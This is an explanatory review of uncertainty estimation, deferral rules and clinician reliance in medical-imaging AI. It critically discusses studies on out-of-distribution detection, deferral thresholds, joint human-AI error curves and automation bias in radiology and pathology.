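With the Inception architecture, the AUC for spotting these patients was 0.876 for the plain network, 0.884 with dropout and 0.898 with SNGP. Removing ambiguous patches and retraining raised SNGP's AUC to 0.949, a larger gain than the GP layer had given. These AUCs come from a score based on the predicted probabilities, which worked better than the GP's own standard deviation.

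With pathology networks, the order reversed. With UNI embeddings, the standard deviation scored 0.967 and the probabilities 0.882. With CONCH embeddings, they scored 0.984 and 0.750. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the pathology networks' richer features. Developers should compare both measures on the embedding they use.

When half the patients had a cancer from outside the lung and nothing screened them out, conformal coverage fell to 47.8%, against a target of 95%. The drop reflects the mix of patients more than a weakness of the model. A set of lung diagnoses can never contain bladder cancer, so coverage is zero for half the patients and about 95% for the rest, which averages to about 47.5%.

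Screening restores the coverage, but the threshold that caught 99% of the foreign cancers also rejected 39% of the lung cancer patients. In a laboratory where ten in 1,000 submitted cases are foreign, it would reject about 386 lung cancer patients to stop those ten. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a threshold chosen on known foreign cancers may fail on others. TRUECAM therefore widens its prediction sets to allow for foreign slides that pass the screening. The wider set is still wrong for a patient with bladder cancer, and it helps only because the system treats a set containing both lung cancers as a refusal to answer.

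Rare cancers of the same organ are harder still to detect. Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, tested 41 detection methods on more than 14,700 slides, again with the two common lung cancers as the known classes. The probability of the predicted diagnosis performed poorly, with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.81 for cancers of the brain, breast, colon and pancreas. A threshold that accepted 95% of the known lung cancers also accepted about 80% of the cancers from these other organs.

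Kahya and colleagues' method compares a slide with a text description and one example slide of each known diagnosis. It scored at least 0.95 on those cancers but 0.87 on rare lung cancers such as small-cell carcinoma. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an embedding lies from the training classes, scored 0.80 on the rare cancers. The rival methods may have been at a disadvantage because Kahya and colleagues ran them on a network designed for images but fed it slide embeddings, which are lists of numbers.

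None of the 41 methods was a GP. The Mahalanobis result is the closest guide to how a GP might perform, since both methods depend on distances between embeddings. On the other cancers, the Mahalanobis method scored 0.91 to 0.95 with whole-slide embeddings, but only 0.62 to 0.84 with embeddings pooled from patches.

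## Setting a threshold for handing cases to a clinician

The simplest deferral rule sends a case to a clinician when its uncertainty score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the clinician's workload but leaves the AI with more cases it is likely to get wrong. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), which tests AI models on brain scans, credits Chow's reject option with first formalising this trade-off between making errors and abstaining.

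### Drawing the curve

A developer with a trained classifier can set the threshold as follows.

1. Collect labelled cases from patients who played no part in training or calibration, and divide these patients into a tuning group and a test group.
2. Rank the tuning cases from most to least certain.
3. For each possible threshold, compute the *coverage*, which is the share of cases the AI keeps, and the AI's error rate on those cases. Plotting one against the other gives the *risk–coverage curve*.
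4. Add the clinicians' errors on the deferred cases, and choose the threshold that does the least harm with the staff available.
5. Fix the threshold and apply it once to the test group.
6. Repeat the check on local cases at each new hospital, and after any change of scanner or stain.

The test group is necessary because the lowest point of a noisy curve is partly due to luck. Small error counts are also easy to over-interpret. If the AI makes no mistakes on 300 cases it keeps, its true error rate on such cases could still be 1%. A threshold is also hard to judge without its coverage, the share of cases the AI keeps, and the 0.02 cut-off for the attention model AGP lacks this figure.

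### Clinicians make errors too

The usual curve counts only the AI's errors, so it nearly always improves as the AI keeps fewer cases. A threshold chosen from this curve alone would therefore usually send every case to a clinician.

Suppose an AI makes 50 errors on 1,000 slides, and 30 of them are among the 200 slides it is least certain about. Deferring those 200 to clinicians lowers the AI's error rate from 5% on all the slides to 2.5% on the 800 it keeps. The overall error rate also depends on how accurately the clinicians diagnose the deferred slides.

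| Rule | AI errors | Clinician errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides every slide | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Defer 200, clinicians wrong on 10% | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Defer 200, clinicians wrong on 16% | 20 | 32 | 52 |

The AI was wrong on 15% of the deferred slides, so deferral reduces errors only if clinicians are wrong on fewer than 15% of them. Their error rate on all slides can't establish this, because slides that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. A small pilot may also be inconclusive. If clinicians make 20 errors on 200 deferred slides, the 95% interval for their error rate is about 7% to 15%.

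Deferring more slides can undo the gain. Suppose the AI would make 8 errors on the next 200 slides and clinicians would make 14. Both make fewer errors on these slides than on the first 200, but the AI's errors fall by more, so deferring these slides as well raises the total from 40 errors to 46.

Konuk, Welch and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, put both kinds of error into one curve:

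$$\text{JRC}(\tau) = R_m(\tau) + R_h(\tau)$$

where $\tau$ is the coverage, and $R_m$ and $R_h$ are the errors of the model and the humans, each divided by the total number of cases. In the table's second row, JRC is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. An uncertainty score that ranks cases at random gives a straight line between the humans' error rate and the model's. A useful score gives a curve that dips below it.

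The test used ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients at 20 centres. About 14 doctors had assessed each examination, which makes the dataset unusually good for measuring human error. Doctors made more mistakes on the cases where the AI was less certain, but below some level of certainty they still did better than the AI. The combined system beat both doctors and AI, but its results got worse when it deferred more than a certain share of cases to doctors. On images from unfamiliar ultrasound machines, its F1 score was about 4% higher than that of either alone, and it used 75% less of the doctors' time.

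These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because for each type of model, Konuk and colleagues report whichever uncertainty measure gave the lowest combined error at any threshold. A hospital would have to make that choice before seeing the results.

They found no clear winner among seven methods, including dropout and ensembles, but singled out temperature scaling as the best support for doctors on familiar data. Temperature scaling does not change the ranking of single images, so it can affect the ranking of patients only through the way the system combines their images. It scored 0.394 on their summary measure of the joint curve over coverages from 50% to 100%, the same as the plain network.

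### Missed cancers and false alarms

Counting errors gives a missed cancer the same weight as a false alarm. Suppose the AI's 50 errors consist of 10 missed cancers and 40 false alarms. On the 200 deferred slides, the AI would miss 2 cancers and raise 28 false alarms, while the clinicians would miss 8 and raise 12. Deferral then lowers the total from 50 errors to 40, but raises the number of missed cancers from 10 to 16. If a missed cancer is as bad as 20 false alarms, the harm rises from the equivalent of 240 false alarms to 344.

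With calibrated probabilities, the costs can determine the rule directly. Let $p$ be the probability of tumour, $C$ the cost of a missed cancer, 1 the cost of a false alarm and $r$ the cost of a clinician's reading. If clinicians have sensitivity $s$ and specificity $t$, the expected costs are

$$\text{AI: } \min(Cp,\; 1-p) \qquad \text{Clinician: } C\,p\,(1-s) + (1-p)(1-t) + r$$

The AI should defer a slide whenever the expected loss is lower with a clinician's reading. Suppose the clinician's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9 ($s = t = 0.9$), and a reading is weighted a tenth as heavily as a false positive ($r = 0.1$). If both errors are weighted equally, the AI should defer slides with a cancer probability between 20% and 80%. If a missed cancer is weighted 20 times as heavily as a false positive, the range moves to between 1.1% and 28%. A slide at 45% should then count as positive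 without a clinician's reading, while a slide at 2% needs one. Any score that measures closeness to 50% would wrongly prioritize the 45% slide for review over the 2% slide.

This range depends on how common the disease is. *Answer or Defer?* notes that deferral decisions based on such probabilities shift when the class balance shifts. In the earlier example, where prevalence falls from 50% to 10%, a stated probability of 9% corresponds to an actual probability of about 1.1%. Without a correction, the rule would unnecessarily send clinicians all the slides with stated probabilities between 1.1% and 9%, even though their actual probabilities are below about 1.1%.

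The formula doesn't use a Gaussian process's standard deviation. Two slides with a 10% predictive probability have the same expected loss, whether the standard deviation is 0.02 or 0.15, because the probability is already an average over the posterior. The standard deviation may still improve the rule by identifying images for which the probability itself is unreliable, and by predicting how well clinicians will do. A pathologist may easily recognise a disease that was missing from the training data, yet be no better than the AI on atypical cells over which experts disagree. A developer can check this by measuring clinicians' accuracy separately on slides with high latent variance and on slides with low variance and a probability near 50%.

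### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

Verboom, Kroes and colleagues tested a deferral rule on breast screening data from the Netherlands, where two radiologists read every mammogram, and published the results in *Radiology* in August 2025. According to *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, RSNA, the data comprised 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. Screening had found 332 cancers, and another 34 were found between screening rounds. The researchers split the women into two equal groups, using one to choose the thresholds and the other to test them.

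The AI gives each examination a malignancy score and an uncertainty. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, two radiologists read the examination as usual. Otherwise, the AI alone decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. According to *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy*, a trade-press summary, the researchers compared eight uncertainty measures, some based on Monte Carlo dropout and some on the output probability. They looked for thresholds that sent as few examinations as possible to radiologists without finding fewer cancers or recalling more women than double reading.

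| | Double reading | AI when certain, otherwise double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations read by radiologists | 100% | 61.9% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 23.9 | 23.7 |

The AI's AUC was 0.96 on examinations where its uncertainty was low and 0.87 on the others, which is good evidence that the uncertainty measure identified examinations on which the AI was less accurate. When the AI decided every case at a cut-off that kept cancer detection level with double reading, it recalled 52.8 women per 1,000.

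There is less evidence that the AI equals two radiologists on the examinations where it was certain. Its sensitivity on these was 85.4%, against 88.9% for double reading. The difference was not statistically significant, but these examinations included only about 77 cancers, so the AI's figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

The best of the eight measures was the entropy of the mean malignancy probability in the most suspicious region, which behaves differently from a Gaussian-process variance. An entropy threshold amounts to a low and a high cut-off on the region's mean probability, so it cannot distinguish an unfamiliar mammogram from an ambiguous one. According to the trade-press summary, simpler measures did at least as well as more intensive ones, so the study gives little reason to run repeated dropout passes.

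One comparison in the study seems to show a much larger benefit from measuring uncertainty, but it may overstate that benefit. When the system ignored uncertainty and sent the examinations with the highest malignancy scores to radiologists, they had to read 91.1% of examinations to maintain the same results. That system never let the AI recall anyone, so it could not make up for dismissing a cancer by finding one that the radiologists had missed. A fairer comparison would have used two cut-offs on the malignancy score, with the AI deciding on examinations below the lower one and above the upper one.

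With the entropy rule, the AI would have confidently dismissed one cancer that screening had found. The woman was 52 and had ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. One of the two original radiologists had also seen nothing suspicious. Her malignancy score was 30 on a scale of 1 to 100. This score is almost certainly not a calibrated probability, because no screening programme would send home a woman with a 30% chance of cancer.

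Of the women recalled under the new rule, 19% would have been recalled by the AI alone. RSNA reports that most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and Verboom suggests that radiologists could also check the AI's recalls. This would add little work, because the AI's own recalls come to about 4.5 per 1,000 examinations, so radiologists would read 62.4% of examinations instead of 61.9%. Over a third of all women would still get an all-clear without a radiologist reading their mammogram.

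The saving in time may be smaller than 38%, because uncertain examinations were more often from younger women with dense breasts and may take longer to read. The study did not measure reading time. All the images came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the numbers probably would not carry over exactly to other countries, such as the US, where a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

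### The same threshold at another hospital

In *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway*, Fransen, Bosma and colleagues (2025) show how much the best threshold can vary between hospitals. They used 15 networks to look for significant prostate cancer on 1,612 MRI scans from three hospitals that had supplied no training data. They took the standard deviation of the 15 predictions as the uncertainty score and chose a threshold for each hospital.

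| Hospital | Threshold | Scans counted as certain | AI's AUC on these scans | Significant workload reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.094 | 33% | 0.72 | 20% |
| B | 0.087 | 34% | 0.78 | 10% |
| C | 0.037 | 31% | 0.95 | None |

Hospital A's threshold is two and a half times hospital C's. Using it at C would leave more scans to the AI than C's own threshold would. The AUC of 0.72 at hospital A also shows that agreement between networks does not guarantee accuracy. The 15 networks had the same design and training data, so they can make the same mistakes.

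Fransen and colleagues obtained the workload reductions by allowing specificity to fall ten percentage points below the radiologists', which means more unnecessary biopsies. With an allowance of five points, no hospital had a significant reduction in workload. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the AI, because patients whom the radiologists considered low-risk had no biopsy and were counted as free of significant cancer. Fransen and colleagues also read Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as barring AI from acting alone in medicine, with few exceptions.

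Konuk and colleagues likewise found that the combined system needed more doctor readings at unfamiliar hospitals, and they warn that a threshold chosen on familiar data may not work there. For a Gaussian process, a new stain could raise the latent variance of every slide, so most slides might exceed a fixed threshold and go to a clinician. Raising the threshold until the deferred share returns to its old level would restore the workload but not necessarily the old error rate. Measuring the new error rate requires local cases with known diagnoses.

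### Learning when to defer

A developer can also train a second model to decide when to defer, using data on both the AI's and the clinicians' mistakes. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example, CoDoC. For each tuning case, CoDoC needs only the AI's confidence score $z$, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, so a hospital can add it to a commercial product without access to its neural network.

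CoDoC maximises a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, with weight $\lambda$ on sensitivity. Consider a score at which the AI would say "no disease". Deferring such cases gains the diseased patients whom the clinician catches, and costs the healthy patients whom the clinician wrongly flags. Deferral therefore pays if

$$\lambda\, p(z, \text{clinician says yes} \mid \text{disease}) > (1-\lambda)\, p(z, \text{clinician says yes} \mid \text{healthy})$$

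When the AI would classify a case as diseased, deferring to the clinician helps if the healthy patients the clinician clears outweigh the diseased patients the clinician misses. CoDoC uses the tuning cases to estimate how both groups are distributed across the AI's scores, then smooths the estimates. Without smoothing, many thresholds fit a small tuning set equally well, with no good way to choose between them. In one American dataset with only 26 cancers for tuning, smoothing gave better results on new patients than searching for thresholds directly.

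On British mammograms from 25,856 women, CoDoC with deferral to double reading had a sensitivity of 68.3% and a specificity of 96.9%, compared with 67.6% and 96.1% for double reading alone. The number of readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. On chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved three of five commercial AI systems.

For the other two systems, Dvijotham and colleagues let CoDoC use up to ten separate deferral ranges and fitted them directly to the test cases, which gives an upper limit on what any rule based on the confidence score could achieve. The limit was barely above the performance of the AI alone. Anyone considering deferral can run this check on existing records before changing how a department works. If the limit is low, deferral might still work with information that the confidence score alone does not contain, such as a GP's latent variance.

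Uncertainty estimates can help a learned rule defer fewer cases to a clinician. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added them to a rule for detecting fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. The share of patients deferred fell from 69% to 36% at the same F1 score of 0.96.

Kampen, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Classification*, adapt the uncertainty estimate to the people who will work with it. In a Bayesian neural network, a developer can make some weights random and keep the others fixed. On two medical tasks, this choice changed how closely the network's uncertainty followed human uncertainty. Kampen and colleagues therefore choose which weights to make random to get the best combined decisions from the network and the human. This aim is sensible, because handing the network's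 uncertain cases to doctors helps little if the doctors are unsure about exactly the same cases. The same idea could guide the choice of kernel or embedding for a GP.

In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) tested learned deferral on actual radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays, pooled into one composite reader, whereas many studies simulate the human readers. The AI was right on 92.0% of findings and the radiologists on 91.9%. A standard learned rule that chose between them also reached 92.0%. A rule with a third option, a radiologist who also sees the AI's output, reached 97.5% and deferred 38% of cases.

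That apparently large gain may have little to do with recognising difficult images, because the rule scored the same 97.5% when its only input was the name of the finding, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart. With that input alone, the rule amounted to a fixed list of who should handle each finding. The list could be useful and is easy to audit, but it sends every suspected fracture to the same reader, however clear the image is.

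### When the radiologist is the uncertain one

Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, also use uncertainty to divide the work, but the uncertainty is the radiologist's. Four radiologists with two to five years' experience in mammography each read 300 examinations, 60 of them with cancer. They could mark a case as uncertain by choosing category 0 (incomplete) or 3 (probably benign) on the standard BI-RADS scale. In one arrangement, the AI then decided those cases. This arrangement hands cases from human to AI instead of from AI to human, and it does not test whether an AI's own uncertainty is a good guide.

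| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 67.3% | 87.3% |
| Radiologist after seeing the AI's output | 70.5% | 86.5% |
| As above, but AI decides uncertain cases | 70.5% | 91.1% |
| The more suspicious of the two | 83.9% | 81.5% |
| AI alone | 80.6% | 75.4% |

The study's abstract lists a specificity of 91.1% for the "more suspicious" arrangement, but the detailed results list that figure for the arrangement in which the AI decides uncertain cases. No arrangement had both the highest sensitivity and the highest specificity.

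Ahmadinejad and colleagues score uncertain readings in two ways, and the table uses the one more favourable to unaided radiologists. With that method, letting the AI decide uncertain cases raises sensitivity by three percentage points over radiologists alone, which is not statistically significant, and gives no gain over showing radiologists the AI's output. With the other method, unaided radiologists' sensitivity is 54.8%, and letting the AI decide uncertain cases seems to add almost 16 percentage points. The gain in specificity holds with both methods.

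### Do clinicians read deferred cases as before?

Retrospective studies like Verboom's reuse readings that radiologists made without AI. They assume that a radiologist who receives a case because the AI was uncertain will read it the same way. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 American clinicians, who chose treatments for hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient could have more than one.

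Each clinician treated three patients without AI and six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the system withheld the wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, and showed a message saying that the model deferred to the clinician. Where the AI was wrong, clinicians who saw its predictions made the right treatment decision 50% of the time, compared with 62% without AI. Withholding the wrong predictions recovered part of this loss. But clinicians who got the message left more conditions untreated than they did without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice.

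The clinicians may have taken a missing AI prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it was not. In the slide example, a rise in clinicians' error rate from 10% to 16% turned a benefit into a loss. The study used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so it isolates the effect of the message and does not test any uncertainty score. To get a realistic joint curve, a hospital should measure clinicians' errors on deferred cases while they work under the deferral rule.

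Prospective studies can capture such effects, but the recent ones in breast screening sort examinations by the AI's estimate of risk instead of its uncertainty. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes one, published in *Nature Medicine*, in which radiologists read only about a third of the examinations. Cancer detection rose by 15%, and recalls rose by nearly as much. Sorting by risk is close to the rule that the cost calculation gives for screening, where most probabilities are very low and a missed cancer is far worse than a false alarm. The GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), estimates that two such schemes would reduce workload by 37% and 44%, with one cancer missed under the second. Both figures are modelled, so they too assume that radiologists would read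 the remaining mammograms as they do now.

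## How clinicians weigh an AI's prediction

Most AI products for medical images show a clinician a prediction, and the clinician makes the diagnosis. Adding an uncertainty estimate can help only if clinicians misuse predictions shown without one in ways that the estimate would correct.

### Following and overriding

A clinician can follow the AI or override it, and the AI can be right or wrong.

| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
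|---|---|---|
| Clinician follows the AI | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| Clinician overrides the AI | Under-reliance | Appropriate override |

*Automation bias* is a tendency to over-rely on automated advice. It can lead a clinician to accept a false alarm or to miss a disease that the AI also missed. But some over-reliance is unavoidable when using the AI. A radiologist who cannot tell whether a shadow is a tumour does well to follow an AI that is right about 90% of such shadows, even though this means being wrong about one in ten. A radiologist who ignores the AI completely is never misled by it, so a low rate of over-reliance is good only if under-reliance is also low.

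Filling in the table also requires knowing what the clinician would have decided without the AI. If a radiologist and the AI both miss a cancer, the case looks like over-reliance, even if the radiologist had already missed it before seeing the AI's answer. Researchers therefore need to record the clinician's diagnosis before and after showing the AI's output.

In an experiment by Chen, Liu and colleagues (*Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, 2025), eight radiologists each read prostate MRI scans of 75 patients, 23 of whom had clinically significant cancer. For each scan they made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer (cancer or no cancer, with any suspicious area outlined), and then made a final diagnosis.

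The AI was wrong in 184 of the 600 readings, and the radiologists' final diagnosis matched its wrong answer in 120 of those 184. In 112 of the 120, the radiologist had made the same mistake before seeing the AI's answer, so radiologists switched from a correct diagnosis to the AI's wrong one in only eight readings. Counting all 120 matches as over-reliance would give a rate of 65%, which overstates the AI's influence.

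The next table covers the 181 readings in which the radiologist and the AI disagreed at first.

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist switched to the AI's answer | 29 | 8 |
| Radiologist kept the first diagnosis | 80 | 64 |

The radiologists switched to the AI's answer in 27% of the disagreements in which it was right and 11% of those in which it was wrong, or 20% overall. They had some sense of when to trust it, but they lost far more correct diagnoses through under-reliance than through over-reliance. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 66.2%, while the AI alone scored 69.3%. Individual habits varied widely, with one radiologist switching in six of eight disagreements and another in two of 23.

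These counts also limit what an uncertainty estimate could add. If it had helped the radiologists pick the right side in every disagreement, and they had kept every correct diagnosis that the AI shared, their accuracy would have been 81%. In the other 19% of readings, the radiologist and the AI were both wrong from the start, so choosing between them could not have helped.

### Showing the AI's answer first

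At least 30 days later, the same radiologists read 100 scans, 50 of them from the first experiment. This time they first saw how accurate they and the AI had been, and the AI's answer appeared before they made their own diagnosis. Their final diagnoses matched the AI's in 78% of readings, compared with 76% in the first experiment. Chen and colleagues conclude that showing the answer first nudges radiologists to follow it.

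The evidence for this is weak. The AI was more accurate on the second set of scans (76%), so agreement could have risen without radiologists relying on it more. The performance feedback and the new order were also introduced at the same time, so their effects can't be separated. On the 50 shared scans, accuracy was 64.7%, about the same as the 65.7% in the first experiment. The radiologists made no initial diagnosis, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 131 mistakes they shared with the AI were caused by its predictions.

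Both experiments are also smaller than their statistics imply. Chen and colleagues report a 95% interval of 64.7% to 73.8% for the AI's accuracy on the first 75 scans, but their method treats eight readings of the same scan as independent. With only 75 scans, the interval should be about 59% to 80%. Because there were so few scans, their finding that a majority vote of the assisted radiologists beat the AI also deserves little weight. The vote was right on 55 scans and the AI on 52, and in the second experiment the AI was right on one more scan than the vote.

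Asking for an initial diagnosis may reduce reliance on the AI, since a radiologist who has just committed to "no cancer" may be reluctant to change their mind. The alternative is to have the same radiologist read the case with and without AI, several weeks apart. This avoids the commitment, but some diagnoses will differ only because people are inconsistent from day to day.

### Why better information did not help

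The largest of these experiments used both approaches. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The AI, CheXpert, gave a probability for each of several findings. The radiologists read X-rays under four conditions: the image alone, the image with the AI's probabilities, the image with the patient's clinical history, and the image with both.

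In the first design, 159 radiologists read each patient's X-ray only once. In the second, 33 radiologists read 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without AI and then again with it. Agarwal and colleagues scored the answers against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

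The AI ranked patients better than 78% of the radiologists did, with an AUC of 0.85. When the radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, their own were on average 18% closer to them, but their accuracy did not improve on average. The clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4%.

The average effect was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI helped when it gave a finding a probability close to zero and did harm when the probability was in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who were unsure, but made those already confident that a finding was absent do worse. Someone who weighed all the evidence correctly would not, on average, do worse with more of it.

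To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists updated their opinions:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,\log\Lambda + d\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here $q$ is the radiologist's probability without AI and $p$ is their probability with it. The likelihood ratio $\Lambda$ is how many times more likely the AI's output is when the finding is present than when it is absent. An ideal reasoner has $b = d = 1$ and calculates $\Lambda$ given what the X-ray has already shown.

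The estimates were $b = 0.26$ and $d = 0.88$, so the radiologists gave the AI much less weight than their own reading. Agarwal and colleagues call this *automation neglect*. When an AI output should have multiplied the odds of disease by 4, the radiologists multiplied them by only about 1.4. If this had been their only error, the radiologists would still have done better with AI, because they would have adjusted too little but in the right direction.

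The radiologists' second error, which caused the harm, was to treat the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a disease has a prior probability of 50%, and a hazy patch on the X-ray leads a radiologist to raise it to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The AI also gives 80%. If the two opinions are independent, the odds multiply to 16 to 1 and the probability is 94%. If the AI's 80% rests entirely on the same hazy patch, the probability stays at 80%.

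With the estimated weights, the radiologist would end up at 83%. That is too low if the opinions are independent and a little too high if they are not, so in this example the two errors partly cancel.

They don't cancel when the AI's probability is in the middle of the range. Suppose 10% of patients have the disease, the radiologist puts this patient at 50%, and the AI gives 30%. On its own, 30% is evidence for disease, because it is well above the 10% base rate. A radiologist who treats it as independent evidence would raise their estimate from 50% to 59%. But if the AI's figure is based on the same patch, it may be a reason to lower the estimate. In the experiment, the radiologists' average probability rose when the AI gave between 20% and 60%, whereas the ideal reasoner's would have fallen.

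This error would remain even if the AI's probabilities were perfectly calibrated, because the radiologist cannot tell from a prediction of 30% how much of the evidence behind it they have already counted.

The model is less secure than the main result because Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister it and estimated its weights from the 68 radiologists in the second and third designs. The reference standard is expert opinion because most chest findings have no definitive test, but other ways of building the standard gave the same pattern. The main analysis covers two broad findings, and the radiologists had only brief training with the AI.

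Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data for 15 findings, scoring each answer as right or wrong. Accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Radiologists with lower unaided accuracy gained more, and so did those whose confidence was closer to their accuracy. The second result suggests that the clinician's calibration matters as well as the AI's, but the link was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.24) when Martin measured the radiologists' calibration by expected calibration error instead.

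### Reliance in daily practice

Radiologists may give an AI more weight the longer they work with it. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists across 117,063 scans in a hospital system that introduced an AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged in the first year and 12% in the second, after which the rate levelled off. When the AI found no clot, they agreed 97% of the time.

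The fall could mean that the radiologists learned how good the AI was or stopped checking it carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot tell which, because the hospital's records don't include a diagnosis from before the alert. Patient mortality stayed roughly the same, but this is a crude test because radiologists and the AI disagreed on only a small share of scans. Even after years of use, some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots while others accepted nearly all of them.

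### Experience and wrong advice

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 student radiographers with 40 qualified ones. Each was assigned three of 21 X-ray examinations of the arm and hand, and judged whether each examination showed an abnormality. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21. Participants first saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, then its diagnosis with a percentage confidence.

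| | Students | Qualified radiographers |
|---|---|---|
| Reported changing their mind after the heatmap | 23.5% | 14.3% |
| Reported changing their mind after the diagnosis | 32.7% | 19.3% |
| Change in accuracy when the AI was right | +13.0 points | +14.7 points |
| Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong | −9.6 points | −4.3 points |

The students changed their minds more often than the radiographers and lost more when the AI was wrong. But the last row is based on 53 final answers from students and 39 from radiographers, so the difference between −9.6 and −4.3 could easily be due to chance.

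The gains are also hard to interpret. Participants gave their first answers about single images and their last about the whole examination, so some of the improvement may come from seeing every view. Answers given after participants had seen all the views, but before they saw the AI's diagnosis, would have made a better baseline. Rainey and colleagues collected these answers but left them out of the analysis. Many participants also used mobile phones instead of diagnostic screens, which may help explain why accuracy without AI was only 52%.

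The contrast between experience levels was sharper for brain scans. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. In half the scans, the AI wrongly marked a normal vessel as an aneurysm. The three least experienced readers rated these vessels "certainly not" an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in 7 of 30 with it. The three most experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both times.

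With AI, the inexperienced readers also recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the false alarms, compared with nine without it. But their sensitivity also improved the most, from 69% to 100%, while the other two groups were already above 90% and hardly changed. Each group had only three readers, so the size of these differences is very uncertain. Kim and colleagues also told the readers to look at the AI's marks before the original images, which may have strengthened the marks' influence.

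Experience doesn't always protect clinicians against wrong AI suggestions as well as it did there. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when the suggestion was wrong |
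|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists correctly rated fewer than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. The table probably overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, though, because it compares them with right suggestions rather than with unaided reading. Right suggestions may have raised the figures in the middle column.

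These experiments make it likely that inexperienced readers follow wrong advice more often, but the size of the difference is uncertain. They probably also gain more from correct advice. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, found several studies in which less experienced readers benefited more, although many of its subgroups had only one reader. Both patterns have exceptions. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found no clear link between experience and agreement with the AI.

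An uncertainty estimate that made junior readers more cautious about every AI finding could therefore cause more errors than it prevented. To help, it would have to reduce their trust mainly when the AI is wrong.

### When the right answer is disputed

Every cell in the reliance table depends on knowing whether the AI was right. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how unreliable this knowledge can be. The participants were 51 high-school students with no medical training, so the study is more about measurement than about clinicians. They judged 50 knee X-rays for arthritis, once with AI and once without, 28 days apart. In the session with AI, they answered before and after seeing its prediction. According to the dataset's labels, the AI was wrong on 15 images.

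The students changed their answer in 243 of 2,550 readings, 184 times from wrong to right and 59 times from right to wrong, according to the dataset's labels. If nearly all the changes were towards the AI's prediction, the students switched in about 22% of disagreements, close to the rate among the prostate radiologists. Baltay and colleagues class 15.6% of readings, or about 400, as over-reliance. Since only 59 right answers became wrong, in most of these 400 readings the students were already wrong before they saw the prediction.

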